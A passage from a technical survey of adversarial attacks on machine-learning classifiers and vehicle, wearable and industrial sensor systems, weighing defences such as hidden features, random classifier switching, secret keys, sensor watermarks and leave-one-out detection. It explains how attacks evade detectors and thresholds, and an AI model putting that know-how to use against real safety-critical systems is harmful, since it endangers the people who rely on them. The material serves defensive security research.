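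In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (October 2026), the attacker alters the sensor that measures a simulated car's sideways position. The attacker can read the car's heading and rate of turn but cannot change them. A recurrent generator, trained only on recordings of normal driving, produces each false position from these readings and its memory of earlier steps.

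The steering system responded to the false positions by moving the car up to 2.51 metres off course, in a lane that allowed 0.9 metres on either side. The residual test raised an alarm in 0.7 per cent of steps, slightly less often than in normal driving. On a truck simulator with real vehicle electronics, a similar attack changed the speed by almost 8 kilometres an hour.

The researchers then removed parts of the generator. Without memory, its false readings grew out of control, and the residual test flagged 66 per cent of steps. Without access to the heading and rate of turn, the attack stayed hidden, but the largest error fell by two thirds to 0.83 metres, which is probably not enough to push the car out of its lane. Read access to sensors that the attacker could not alter therefore mattered more here than in the water systems, although this comparison rests on one manoeuvre by one simulated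 car.

The researchers also tested five detectors that look for intrusions on a vehicle's internal network. The two that monitor only the altered signal flagged 0.1 per cent of the attack samples, while the three that compare several signals flagged 23 to 28 per cent. The researchers count all five as evaded, but that is generous. The detectors' thresholds allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of normal samples, so the three that compare signals flagged attack samples more than 20 times as often as normal ones. A system that counted alarms over even a short period would have a good chance of noticing the attack. The car's measured heading and rate of turn still reflected its real movement, and the attacker could not alter them to match the false position.

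## Defences that keep part of the input secret

The attack on the simulated car lost two thirds of its effect when the attacker could no longer read the heading and rate of turn, so an operator might want to hide as many inputs as possible. But security engineers are usually wary of relying on secrecy because of a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. *Sitatapatra* (2019) summarises it as the principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a key becomes public.

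*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) applies this principle to classifiers. It assumes the attacker knows the design and the training data and can see the output for any input, but doesn't have the key. An operator can choose a key at random and replace it after a leak. A hidden sensor reading makes a poor key by this standard, because it depends on events the attacker may be able to observe in other ways.

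### Three kinds of secret

An operator can hide the current values of some inputs, which inputs the classifier uses, or how the inputs relate to one another. An attacker needs different things to recover each.

| Secret | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Current values | The wrist readings of a person wearing three devices | Visible inputs that correlate with the hidden ones, and data or model scores from which to learn the connection |
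| Choice of inputs | Which 5 of 10 sensors a classifier uses | Test inputs and the classifier's responses to them, or data for training a similar classifier |
| Relations between inputs | The layout of a power grid | A long enough record of normal readings |

The attacker has to estimate current values again for every attack, but can keep using either of the other secrets until the operator changes it. The attacks on power grids, for instance, used past readings to train a substitute for the hidden grid model. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) proposes adding random nonlinear distortions to the sensor measurements. The distortions grow when someone disturbs the plant, which makes the plant's model harder to learn during an attack.

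*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes commercial malware detectors that use both known features, such as the system calls a program makes, and undisclosed ones, such as the program's reputation score. An attacker may know neither that the detector uses the score nor what the score is.

### Holding half the features in reserve

In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues propose hiding which features the deployed classifier uses. They train it on only a random half of the features. The attacker can set all the features and submit unlimited test inputs, but sees only whether the classifier accepts each one.

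Suppose legitimate items have $X_1 = X_2 = 1$ and malicious ones have $X_1 = X_2 = 0$. If the deployed classifier checks only $X_1$, the attacker soon learns to set it to 1. Testing never reveals the right value of $X_2$, because changing it doesn't affect the classifier's output. An attacker who guesses will get $X_2$ right half the time, but would get ten such features right once in 1,024 attempts on average.

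This defence gives the operator a second set of features that the attacker had no reason to imitate. It doesn't prevent the attack, but the operator can use these features to notice that something is wrong and to train a new classifier.

Sethi and colleagues tested the idea on five datasets. Their attacker collects accepted test inputs, trains 50 simple classifiers, each on a random half of the features, and builds the attack from inputs on which these classifiers strongly agree. The last two columns show the share of attack inputs that the deployed classifier accepts and the share that a classifier trained on the reserved features accepts.

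| Dataset | Features | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, half the features | Evade deployed classifier | Evade reserve classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 67% |
| CAPTCHA (people or bots, from mouse movements) | 26 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 65% |
| Phishing (harmful or harmless web pages) | 46 | 93.1% | 89.4% | 99% | 47% |
| Digits, 0 or 8 | 16 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 99% | 32% |
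| Digits, 1 or 7 | 16 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 99% | 32% |

The reserved features would have caught between a third and two thirds of the attack inputs. This would help defenders notice an attack, but a replacement classifier would still let many of the same inputs through.

The attacker in these tests didn't try to predict the reserved features. Sethi and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the original training data, and the defence depends heavily on this assumption. Someone who wants to pass as a human user could record their own mouse movements and copy all 26 features, including the 13 the classifier ignores. In the synthetic data, every feature of a legitimate item has an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so an attacker who had worked out the right range for one feature could try it for all the others.

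Sethi and colleagues argue that their method respects Kerckhoffs's principle because the attacker knows that all the features exist. The list of reserved features works like a key, but it is awkward to replace. Once the operator starts using those features, the attacker can test them like any others, and the operator has to find new ones to reserve.

### A test in which the attacker did not fill the gap

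Suciu and colleagues' work seems to make a strong case for hiding inputs. They attacked a network that recognises the handwritten digits of MNIST. An attacker with white-box access succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The success rate fell to 3 per cent when the researchers hid a frame around the edge of each image containing 32 per cent of the features, and was 7 per cent with a wider frame containing 62 per cent. They conclude that feature secrecy is a promising direction for defences.

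However, the attacker who could not see the frame also had no access to the network. This attacker trained a substitute network on cropped images, chose a perturbation for it, and hoped the perturbation would still work on the complete image. Other attackers in the same study saw every pixel but had to use a substitute with a different structure or different training images, and they succeeded only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Using a substitute therefore probably accounts for most of the drop from 80 per cent, and the hidden pixels for the smaller remaining drop to 3 or 7 per cent.

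Even that drop may overstate the value of secrecy. MNIST digits have a blank margin around them, so an attacker could have filled in the narrower frame almost perfectly with zeros. The attacker in the experiment instead used a model that didn't take those pixels as input, so the result doesn't show how well the defence works against an attacker who estimates them.

Suciu and colleagues found a similar pattern when the attacker tampered with the training data of an Android malware detector. The attack succeeded half the time when the attacker had full knowledge, 12 per cent when they knew 60 per cent of the features, and 3 per cent when they knew 20 per cent. This attacker did not estimate the missing features either.

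### Switching between classifiers at random

An operator can also keep changing which features the classifier uses. In *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012) tried this on a spam filter. They condensed about 250,000 word counts into 20 features, drew two random subsets of ten, and trained one classifier on each. The filter then switched between the two classifiers at random.

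| Filter | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier with all 20 features | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Two classifiers with 10 features each, used at random | 96.2% | 86.8% |

Colbaugh and colleagues calculated the best attack on each filter separately. The attacker facing the second filter therefore knew both classifiers, and the only secret was which one would check a given message. The second filter lost about two percentage points of accuracy in normal use and gained about 21 under attack. The researchers call the test preliminary. It used 2,000 emails, and the attacker had to apply the same shift to all of them.

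A spammer can also send a message more than once. If a message fools only one of the two classifiers, a single copy gets through half the time, but five copies have a 97 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Random switching therefore protects best when a failed attempt hurts the attacker, for example by raising an alarm or locking an account.

Sethi and colleagues showed that repetition can also help an attacker prepare. They trained many classifiers on random subsets of features, and their system accepted each input with a probability equal to the share of classifiers that would accept it. This randomness cut the success of an unsuspecting attacker by 22.9 per cent on average. A second attacker submitted each test input five times and kept only those that the system accepted every time. An input with an 80 per cent chance of acceptance passes this test about a third of the time,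 while one with a 99 per cent chance passes 95 per cent of the time. The attacker therefore keeps mostly inputs that nearly all the classifiers would accept. Repetition raised the success rate again by 16.7 per cent, which undid most of the defence's benefit.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) gives some theoretical support for randomising. In its model, where the defender and the attacker each respond to the other, the defender must randomise the classification rule. The best mixture uses only a small set of simple rules, each of which applies a threshold to the attacker's benefit from the attack. This result doesn't show that choosing features at random, which is a cruder method, works well.

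### Five sensors out of ten

Suppose a classifier secretly uses 5 of 10 sensors and the attacker controls 2. There are 252 ways to choose the five sensors, and 56 of them leave out both of the attacker's. The probability that at least one compromised sensor is in use is therefore

$$1 - \frac{\binom{8}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = 1 - \frac{56}{252} = \frac{196}{252} \approx 0.78$$

The attacker has no influence in the other 22 per cent of cases. But the selection can also help the attacker. Suppose the classifier averages the sensors it uses and compares the result with a threshold, and the attacker can shift each compromised sensor by up to $\varepsilon$.

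| Compromised sensors in use | Number of selections | Probability | Largest shift in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 22% | 0 |
| One | 140 | 56% | $0.2\varepsilon$ |
| Both | 56 | 22% | $0.4\varepsilon$ |

If the classifier used all ten sensors, the attacker could always shift their average by $0.2\varepsilon$. With five secret sensors, the expected shift is also $0.2\varepsilon$, so secrecy makes the attacker's influence less certain but does not reduce it on average. Secrecy lowers the success rate of an attacker who needs a shift of $0.1\varepsilon$ from 100 to 78 per cent, but raises that of an attacker who needs $0.3\varepsilon$ from zero to 22 per cent.

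In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2015) describe the same danger in spam filters, where using fewer features may let an attacker get a message through by changing fewer words. They recommend choosing features by a combined score, $G + \lambda S$, where $G$ measures accuracy in normal use, $S$ is the average number of changes an attacker needs, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to $S$. Random selection does not take $S$ into account. Choosing features by the combined score made the filter significantly harder to evade, including for an attacker who had only a substitute filter trained on 500 emails.

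The operator also has to decide how often to change the selection of sensors. If it stays fixed, the attacker can alter one compromised sensor at a time and see whether the output changes. If the operator draws a new selection for every decision, the attacker can try again, and after three attempts there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one selection included a compromised sensor.

There are also only 252 possible selections, so an attacker who knows how the classifier works can calculate the loss for every one and choose the perturbation with the best average. This is an exact version of the expected-loss attack.

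### Why a good backup is also a good clue

Hiding the current values of a sensor leads to a more basic difficulty, which rests on three premises:

1. A hidden input hinders the attacker only if its value affects which perturbation works.
2. An attacker with suitable data can predict a hidden input from the visible ones as accurately as the connection between them allows.
3. If the hidden sensor fails, the operator has to make do with the same visible inputs, and can replace the missing reading no more accurately than the attacker can predict it.

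If an attacker cannot predict a hidden input from the visible ones, the operator cannot replace it that way when its sensor fails. The classifier's decisions also depend on that input, so the failure will do more damage. A hidden input that closely follows the visible ones is easy to replace, but keeping it secret achieves little.

If the readings are normally distributed and a hidden reading has a correlation of $\rho$ with a visible one, the best prediction of the hidden reading has a typical error of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ standard deviations, as in the example with the sum of two inputs. The error is 0.31 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.95, and 0.95 for a correlation of 0.3, which is hardly better than having no visible reading. These figures apply equally to both sides of the trade-off, the attacker who cannot see the sensor and the operator whose sensor has broken.

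The argument shows why an operator should not expect an input to be both secret and reliable. But it does not account for differences between the attacker and the operator, who may need different levels of accuracy and have different data. It also applies only if the hidden input is a measurement of something.

### Small errors, missing data and fresh randomness

An estimation error that hardly matters to the operator may make an attack fail. Most inputs lie well away from the decision boundary, so the operator can often replace a failed sensor's reading with a rough estimate and still get the right class. An attacker with a tight limit on the perturbation has less room for error. But in the wearable experiment, a poor estimator made only some of the attacks fail, so an operator could not rely on estimation errors to stop them all. An attacker who expects errors can also use the expected-loss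 attack.

The attacker may lack the data to learn how hidden inputs relate to visible ones. A hospital or a power company has complete records of its own sensors, while an intruder may have only a few days of readings from one device. The operator may then be able to estimate the hidden reading easily from other sensors, while the attacker still finds it hard to predict. This is probably the most realistic reason to expect some benefit from hiding a reading, but the advantage can disappear if the records leak or someone publishes similar ones. A bank in a shared model could train its estimator on the model's scores without the true values of the hidden inputs, which is why PRIVEE distorts those scores.

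*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of attack, which uses a chip's power consumption to learn about the images a neural network is processing. The attacker trains on the public ImageNet collection, which the researchers acknowledge works for victims whose images resemble those in ImageNet but may not work for proprietary images.

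Fresh randomness avoids the dilemma. If the operator draws a random number for each decision, an attacker can't predict it from the visible inputs. The number carries no information about the outside world, so the classifier doesn't need a backup for it. However, the randomness makes the system less accurate or its operation less smooth.

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) describes two ways control engineers use this idea. They can switch at random between the sensors that check for an attack, or they can add a small random signal, called a watermark, to the system. For example, if the operator slightly varies a pump's speed at random, the genuine pressure readings will show matching changes, but a replay of yesterday's readings will not.

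A watermark works only while the attacker cannot see its effects. An attacker who can read the true pressure before replacing it can copy those effects into the false readings. The random signal also disturbs the process slightly, even when nobody is attacking.

The side-channel study tested a defence that disturbed the chip's power pattern according to a fixed, public rule. At its strongest setting, the defence limited the attacker's accuracy to 45.5 per cent on one of the five networks tested, but training on disturbed examples raised it to 56.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that a fixed public rule is obfuscation rather than a robust defence, and that a fresh secret pattern for each use is more likely to resist such an attacker.

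### Secret keys and stand-ins for them

Some defences transform the whole input with a secret key before passing it to the classifier. The key acts as a hidden input that an attacker cannot predict from sensor readings, but the same key usually stays in use for a long time.

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a classifier that scrambles each image in blocks according to a secret key. The paper reports that the classifier remained robust against attackers who guessed a key and attackers who averaged their gradients over 30 keys.

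Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, found a way to attack such defences without guessing the key. Their attacker knows the classifier $f$ and its training data, and trains a stand-in $h$ for the secret transformation by solving

$$\min_{h}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,L\big(f(h(x)),\, y\big)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary image and $y$ is its correct class. The attacker keeps the classifier $f$ fixed and adjusts $h$ until $f$ gives correct answers again, then runs projected gradient descent through $h$ and $f$ together. The stand-in $h$ only has to produce inputs that $f$ classifies correctly, even if they differ from what the true transformation would produce. The bank's estimator likewise learned to produce features that led to the right scores.

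Rusu and colleagues used this method to break a defence that shuffles the pixels within blocks of an image, which earlier researchers had assumed was robust. They also tried it on their own defence, which trains a small neural network to reproduce each image and passes that network's internal values to the classifier. A secret 64-bit number determines how the training starts and the order in which it uses the pixels. The attack with the stand-in was the most successful they found against this defence. It still had difficulty, but they do not claim that the defence is robust.

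*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that rounds every pixel value to a nearby prime number, using a secret bit to choose whether to round up or down. For example, a brightness of 0.38 is treated as 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so it becomes either 0.37 or 0.41. The detector compares how an image relates to its neighbours before and after rounding, because an attack tends to disturb the two relationships differently.

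The detector was more than 95 per cent accurate on 12 of 13 standard attacks. Kaul and colleagues then tested attackers who knew everything except the secret bits. These attackers averaged over the possible values of those bits and tried to make the two versions of the image agree, which lowered detection to between 84 and 90 per cent on three image datasets.

The secret bits change the image very little. With values rounded to four digits, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so a bit changes a pixel's value by no more than 0.0036 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. An attacker can therefore estimate the rounded image quite closely without knowing any of the bits. The difficulty of fooling two different representations at once may protect the system more than the secret does.

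A secret key may limit the damage to other systems even if it doesn't protect the one under attack. An attacker who can observe the inputs and outputs of a system protected by *Sitatapatra* can still construct adversarial examples for it, but those examples no longer work on a system with a different key. This matters to a manufacturer with thousands of identical devices, although the researchers add that a separate key for every unit would be impractical for products that cost only a few dollars.

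### Testing a secret fairly

A defence can look strong because researchers tested it against an attacker who ignored it. Rusu and colleagues report that several defences that transformed the input did well in standard tests, but later researchers designed attacks specifically for them and found little or no robustness. Those researchers called their attacks adaptive and argued that each defence needs to be tested against an adaptive attack of its own.

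When a defence uses random numbers, an adaptive attacker should at least repeat queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a defence that misleads attackers by sometimes reporting a high version of the loss and sometimes a low one. The researchers rejected a random form because the attacker could send the same input until both versions appeared, then use the higher one as a reliable guide. If the two were equally likely, the attacker would see both within five queries 94 per cent of the time.

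Testing a defence requires more than one adaptive attack, because each exploits a different weakness. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests its defence against one attacker who averages repeated answers and another who looks for patterns in them, and reports the more successful attacker's result. Averaging removes random noise, but it doesn't help if the defence always pushes the answers in the same wrong direction.

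An adaptive attacker facing a hidden sensor trains an estimator to predict its readings, using as much data from other people, other sites or earlier periods as an intruder could plausibly collect. Sethi and Suciu each tested hidden features without such an attacker, so their results are likely to overstate the protection.

A useful test would compare several attackers under the same limit on the perturbation:

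- a clairvoyant attacker
- attackers with estimators of different quality, using both the plug-in and the expected-loss attack
- an attacker with a universal perturbation

Suppose an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the attacker can see every input, 70 per cent when the attacker uses a single estimator for the hidden sensor's reading, and 40 per cent when the attacker uses a universal perturbation instead. Hiding the sensor has then cut the success rate by 20 percentage points. If the researchers had tested only the universal perturbation against the hidden sensor, they would have put the reduction at 50 points.

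The results should show the attack's success rate at each level of estimator error, because a single figure becomes outdated when someone trains a better estimator. If success hardly changes as the error grows, hiding the sensor offers little protection, however accurate the estimator is. If success drops sharply at a certain error, the operator can ask how much data an attacker would need to get below that error. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata came close to this test by comparing estimators trained on three and five people, but they had no clairvoyant attacker, one who sees the hidden input, for comparison.

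The average error alone can be misleading, as in the example of the wrist that swings either forwards or backwards. Researchers should therefore report errors separately for each hidden input and check whether the estimator misses any likely values. Adding artificial noise to a good estimate is a convenient way to produce larger errors, but a badly trained estimator makes different kinds of mistakes, so training several estimators on different amounts of data is safer.

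Testers should also state whether the attacker knows that there is a defence. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, some of them trained or modified to resist attacks. The attackers, who had to prepare their perturbations on substitute models, did better with a resistant substitute against resistant targets and with an ordinary one against ordinary targets.

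On CIFAR-10, attacking ordinary targets with an ordinary substitute reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more than using the best resistant substitute. Against resistant targets, choosing the right substitute reduced accuracy by at least 4.6 points more on average. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that an operator can benefit from concealing whether a model is defended. But this secret has only two possible values, so an attacker can guess it or prepare a perturbation for each. To find out how well the system will resist attacks once the secret is known, an operator has to test it against an attacker who already knows it.

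## Defences that rely on sensors the attacker cannot alter

A sensor that the attacker cannot alter gives true readings even if the attacker predicts them perfectly, so the operator can still use them as evidence. A sensor that is only hidden protects a system less as attackers get better at predicting its readings.

Suppose three gauges measure the water level in a tank, and the operator's software uses the middle reading. Two gauges show 50 and 52 centimetres, and an attacker controls the third. Whatever the third gauge reports, the middle reading lies between 50 and 52. An attacker who knows both true readings can choose a value within that range but cannot make the software use 80. If the software averaged the readings instead, the attacker could get 80 by reporting 138. True readings therefore protect the operator only if the software limits how much one false reading can change the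 result.

*Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) assumes that the attacker knows the operator's method and the true state of the system, perhaps from sensors of their own. A defence that works under this assumption does not become weaker when attackers train better estimators.

### Classifying again without the suspect readings

Tsunoda, whose attacker rewrote one of nine blocks in an image of a digit, also proposed a defence that uses the other eight:

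1. The defence measures how strongly each block influences the classifier's answer. It adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting gradients, a method called SmoothGrad.
2. It selects every block whose influence exceeds a threshold.
3. For each selected block, a second network classifies the image without that block.
4. The defence compares these answers with the original one.

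The second network sets the missing pixels to zero and scales up its calculations to compensate. It can give several digits a high score at once, and its training penalises leaving out the right digit far more than including a wrong one. The result is a list of the digits that the remaining pixels allow. If $f_{-g}$ is the network's output without block $g$, then for any perturbation $\delta$ confined to that block,

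$$f_{-g}(x + \delta) = f_{-g}(x)$$

The attacker cannot influence this output, however much they know. The defence reports an attack if the original answer gets a low score when one of the selected blocks is missing. It labels the image suspicious if the original answer remains plausible but so do other digits.

Tsunoda tested ten attacks for each of the 24 most successful combinations of true digit, false digit and block.

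| Images | Attack | Suspicious | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered in the top middle block | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Altered in the centre block | 166 | 14 | 0 |
| Altered in the bottom middle block | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| All altered images | 212 | 26 | 2 |
| Unaltered images | 1 | 40 | 59 |

The defence also lists possible true digits. The list included the right digit for 230 of the 240 altered images, and for 132 of them it contained only that digit. Six of the ten failures were 9s that the attacker had turned into 4s by altering the top middle block. A handwritten 9 often differs from a 4 mainly in whether the top is closed, so the other blocks contain little evidence of the true digit.

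### What to do with a suspicious image

The defence is awkward to use because it marks 40 of 100 unaltered images as suspicious. An operator who rejects suspicious images stops 238 of the 240 attacks but also rejects 41 per cent of unaltered images. An operator who accepts suspicious images rejects only 1 per cent of unaltered images but misses 12 per cent of attacks.

The problem is worse when attacks are rare. If an attacker has altered one image in 1,000, a set of 100,000 images includes 100 attacks. Rejecting only the images labelled as attacks would stop about 88 of them, but would also reject about 1,000 genuine images. Rejecting the images labelled suspicious as well would stop 11 more attacks and reject about 40,000 more genuine images. The suspicious label is better used to trigger a simple second check, such as taking another photograph.

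Tsunoda explains that some blocks are needed to recognise certain digits, so removing one leaves several possible answers. Separate sensors observing the same person may overlap more than blocks of one small image do, in which case the defence would produce fewer suspicious results.

Tsunoda trained the generators only against the original classifier, so the attacks were not designed to evade this defence. A better-informed attacker could try to keep the altered block's influence below the threshold, so that the defence never removes that block. The operator could prevent this by leaving out each of the nine blocks in turn, though this would probably make more genuine images look suspicious.

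### Finding the compromised device

Kurniawan and colleagues used this more thorough approach on their wearable sensors, in a study that appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Results in Engineering* in 2024. The operator first groups the sensors that one attacker would probably compromise together, for example because they belong to the same device. The method then leaves out each group in turn. It flags group $r$ if

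$$\left|P_j^{\text{all}} - P_j^{-r}\right| > \beta$$

where $P_j^{\text{all}}$ is the score of activity $j$ with all sensors and $P_j^{-r}$ is its score without the group. The method checks only activities whose score with all sensors exceeds a threshold $\alpha$.

With suitable thresholds, the method missed fewer than 3 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on no more than 6 per cent of unaltered recordings. On average, it flagged 92 per cent of the compromised sensors, and 72 per cent of the sensors it flagged were compromised. The 92 per cent average is puzzling, because nearly all the individual results are 100 per cent and the lowest is 79 per cent.

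The method sometimes detects an attack without identifying which sensors are compromised. When the attacker used the chest device to make lying down look like knee bending, only 22 per cent of the flagged sensors were compromised. Flagging all three devices every time would give the same figure, since the chest device supplies 5 of the 23 channels.

Once the operator knows which device is compromised, the same network can continue without it. When the researchers left out the compromised device, average recognition hardly changed, but some activities became harder to tell apart. Without the ankle device, only 71 per cent of the cases the network reported as climbing stairs were correct. The figure was 76 per cent for sitting without the wrist device and 75 per cent for knee bending without the chest device.

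### How an attack could stay below the threshold

Kurniawan and colleagues argue that attackers cannot avoid this kind of detection, because a successful attack has to change the result when the compromised sensors are included. But they trained their attacks only to fool the network with all sensors, not to stay below the detection threshold.

Suppose a person is walking, and the chest and wrist readings alone give climbing stairs a score of 0.85. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an ankle attack that raises this score to 1.00 triggers an alarm. An attack that raises it only to 0.90 doesn't trigger one when the method leaves out the ankle, and the network still reports climbing stairs.

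The experiments counted an activity as recognised when its score exceeded 0.60. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an attacker can therefore pass this check only if the untouched sensors already give the false activity a score of at least about 0.50. The operator should set $\alpha$ no higher than 0.60, because otherwise the method would ignore some activities that the network recognises.

The attacker also has to pass the checks that leave out the other devices. An estimator would help the attacker predict the results of those checks, which depend partly on readings the attacker cannot see.

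### Measuring how much depends on one device

Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2024), in *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, propose a measure of how much a system depends on each group of sensors. The criticality of group $g$ for a true activity $i$ and a false one $j$ is

$$C_g(i,j) = \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{d \in D_i} P_j^{-g}(d)$$

where $D_i$ contains the recordings of activity $i$. A value near 1 means that the remaining sensors cannot rule out $j$ when the person is doing $i$. Most values for the wearable system were close to zero, but the table shows some of the exceptions.

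| Device left out | True activity | False activity | Criticality | With the activities swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | Walking | Climbing stairs | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| Ankle | Bending forward | Knee bending | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Wrist | Sitting | Standing | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Wrist | Sitting | Raising the arms | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Wrist | Raising the arms | Standing | 0.99 | 0.24 |

High values also show where an attacker is most likely to evade detection, since the untouched sensors' readings are already consistent with the false activity. But the detector in the earlier study caught every successful ankle attack that made walking look like climbing stairs. Those attackers did not try to keep the score close to what the other sensors indicated, and the two studies trained their networks separately.

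Separately trained networks can have different weak points. Without the wrist device, the earlier network predicted sitting too often, while the later one tended to confuse sitting with standing. An operator therefore needs to measure criticality on the network in use.

Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata suggest adding sensors until no group of them is critical for any distinction that matters. They acknowledge that each added device gives attackers another possible way in. A new sensor that runs the same software as the old one might be vulnerable to the same attack, in which case adding it would not help the operator.

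### One false source can outweigh two true ones

True readings are not enough to protect a model if a false one can dominate its output. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) attacked three models that each combine three sources of data. One recognises actions in a kitchen from video, motion and sound. Another detects road users from a camera image, LiDAR and a depth map calculated from two cameras. The third uses text, video and sound to determine whether a film review is positive.

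The attacker could see all three sources but could change only one, and only slightly. The table gives the percentage of kitchen verbs and review opinions that the models got right, and the detection score for cars. The last column shows the results for a model that never uses the attacked source.

| Task and attacked source | Ordinary model, no attack | Ordinary model, attacked | Defended model, attacked | Source left out |
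|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, video | 59.0 | 0.1 | 48.0 | 55.8 |
| Kitchen, motion | 59.0 | 0.2 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Kitchen, sound | 59.0 | 0.1 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| Cars, camera | 93.5 | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars, LiDAR | 93.5 | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Cars, stereo depth | 93.5 | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Reviews, sound | 79.8 | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Reviews, video | 79.8 | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Reviews, text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

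Two unaltered sources would have been enough for a good answer in nearly every case, but the ordinary models often failed almost completely. Averaging the outputs of three separate models worked no better for kitchen actions or cars. An attacker can raise one model's score for a wrong class so high that it outweighs the other two models' moderate scores for the right class.

Yang and colleagues also report that attacks prepared on a single-source model worked on the combined models, even though the attacker did not know the other inputs or how the models combined them. Hiding the other two sources would therefore have done little to protect the ordinary models.

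Their defence adds a small network that compares the three sources and estimates which one, if any, does not fit the others. The model then combines its sources as

$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} o_i\, e_i(z_{-i}) + o_4\, e_4(z)$$

Here $z$ contains the features from all three sources, and $z_{-i}$ leaves out source $i$. Each $e_i$ is a small network that combines the features it receives. The weight $o_i$ is the estimated probability that someone has altered source $i$, and $o_4$ is the probability that all are genuine. During training, the researchers attacked each source in turn and adjusted only the comparison and fusion networks.

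The defended models were about as accurate as the ordinary ones on unaltered data. The attackers knew how the defence worked and designed their perturbations to defeat it, so this was a better test than those of the wearable detectors. However, each search on images or sound took only ten gradient steps, and the perturbations had to be small. The tests did not include attackers who could replace a whole source or compromise two at once.

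The comparison network correctly identified which source had been altered, or that none had, in 94 to 98 per cent of the driving cases but only 67 to 89 per cent of the kitchen cases. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to greater overlap between the driving sensors. Overlap therefore helps the operator notice a false reading, although it also makes a hidden sensor easier for the attacker to guess.

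### An intact radar that the model hardly uses

The camera-radar systems that Zhou and colleagues tested have the same weakness. Blurring the camera image severely degraded their performance even though the radar data were still correct. Some object detectors first look for objects in the image, then keep only the radar points that match them. If the blur hides a car, such a detector may discard the car's radar points.

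Moderate attacks were enough to cause this damage. A moderate vertical blur reduced the detection score of one model, RADIANT, from 0.363 to 0.272, and a stronger blur did not reduce it further. An extra lens in front of the camera cut CRN's score by 23 per cent. Adding half as many false radar points as there were original ones cut CRN's score by only 7 per cent, and a 200 per cent error in the radar distances cut it by 8 per cent.

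Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images. Detections from the other cameras may explain why RADIANT's score stopped falling. If so, these results understate how much the attack harms detection in front of the car.

The study recommends estimating how reliable each sensor currently is, checking whether the sensors agree, and relying on the radar when the camera fails, but it does not test these proposals. With only two sources, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust, so the system also needs another source or some knowledge of how each sensor normally behaves.

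### How many false sensors a system can withstand

According to *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks* (2020), an operator can recover the true state of a system with $s$ compromised sensors if and only if the state can still be determined after removing any $2s$ sensors. The compromised sensors can report any values. The result assumes that the system is linear and that the operator knows the largest number of sensors an attacker could control. Exact recovery also requires readings without noise.

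*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives an example that shows why the number is $2s$. Of five sensors, two indicate one state, two indicate another, and the fifth is consistent with both. If the attacker controls two sensors, either pair could be false, and no calculation can determine which. The three water gauges satisfy the condition for one false gauge, because any one gauge is enough to determine the level.

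Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, give a similar guarantee for classifiers. They divide the features into separate groups, train one model on each group, and let the models vote. An altered feature can change only one vote. Moving a vote from the leading class to the runner-up reduces the gap between them by two, so apart from ties the result is safe against

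$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

altered features, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two vote counts. A result of 15 votes to 4 is therefore safe if the attacker alters up to five features. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) uses the same principle and trains $2b+1$ decision trees to withstand $b$ corrupted features.

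The guarantee holds even if the attacker can read every input. It also covers an attacker who controlled a sensor before training and corrupted its readings in all the training data.

This protection reduces accuracy. The table compares two versions of the method on each dataset. The last two datasets involve predicting numbers, so a prediction counts as accurate if it is within 3 °C of the temperature or 15 per cent of the house price.

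| Dataset | Number of features | Median guarantee | Accuracy | Lower median guarantee | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 75.0% |
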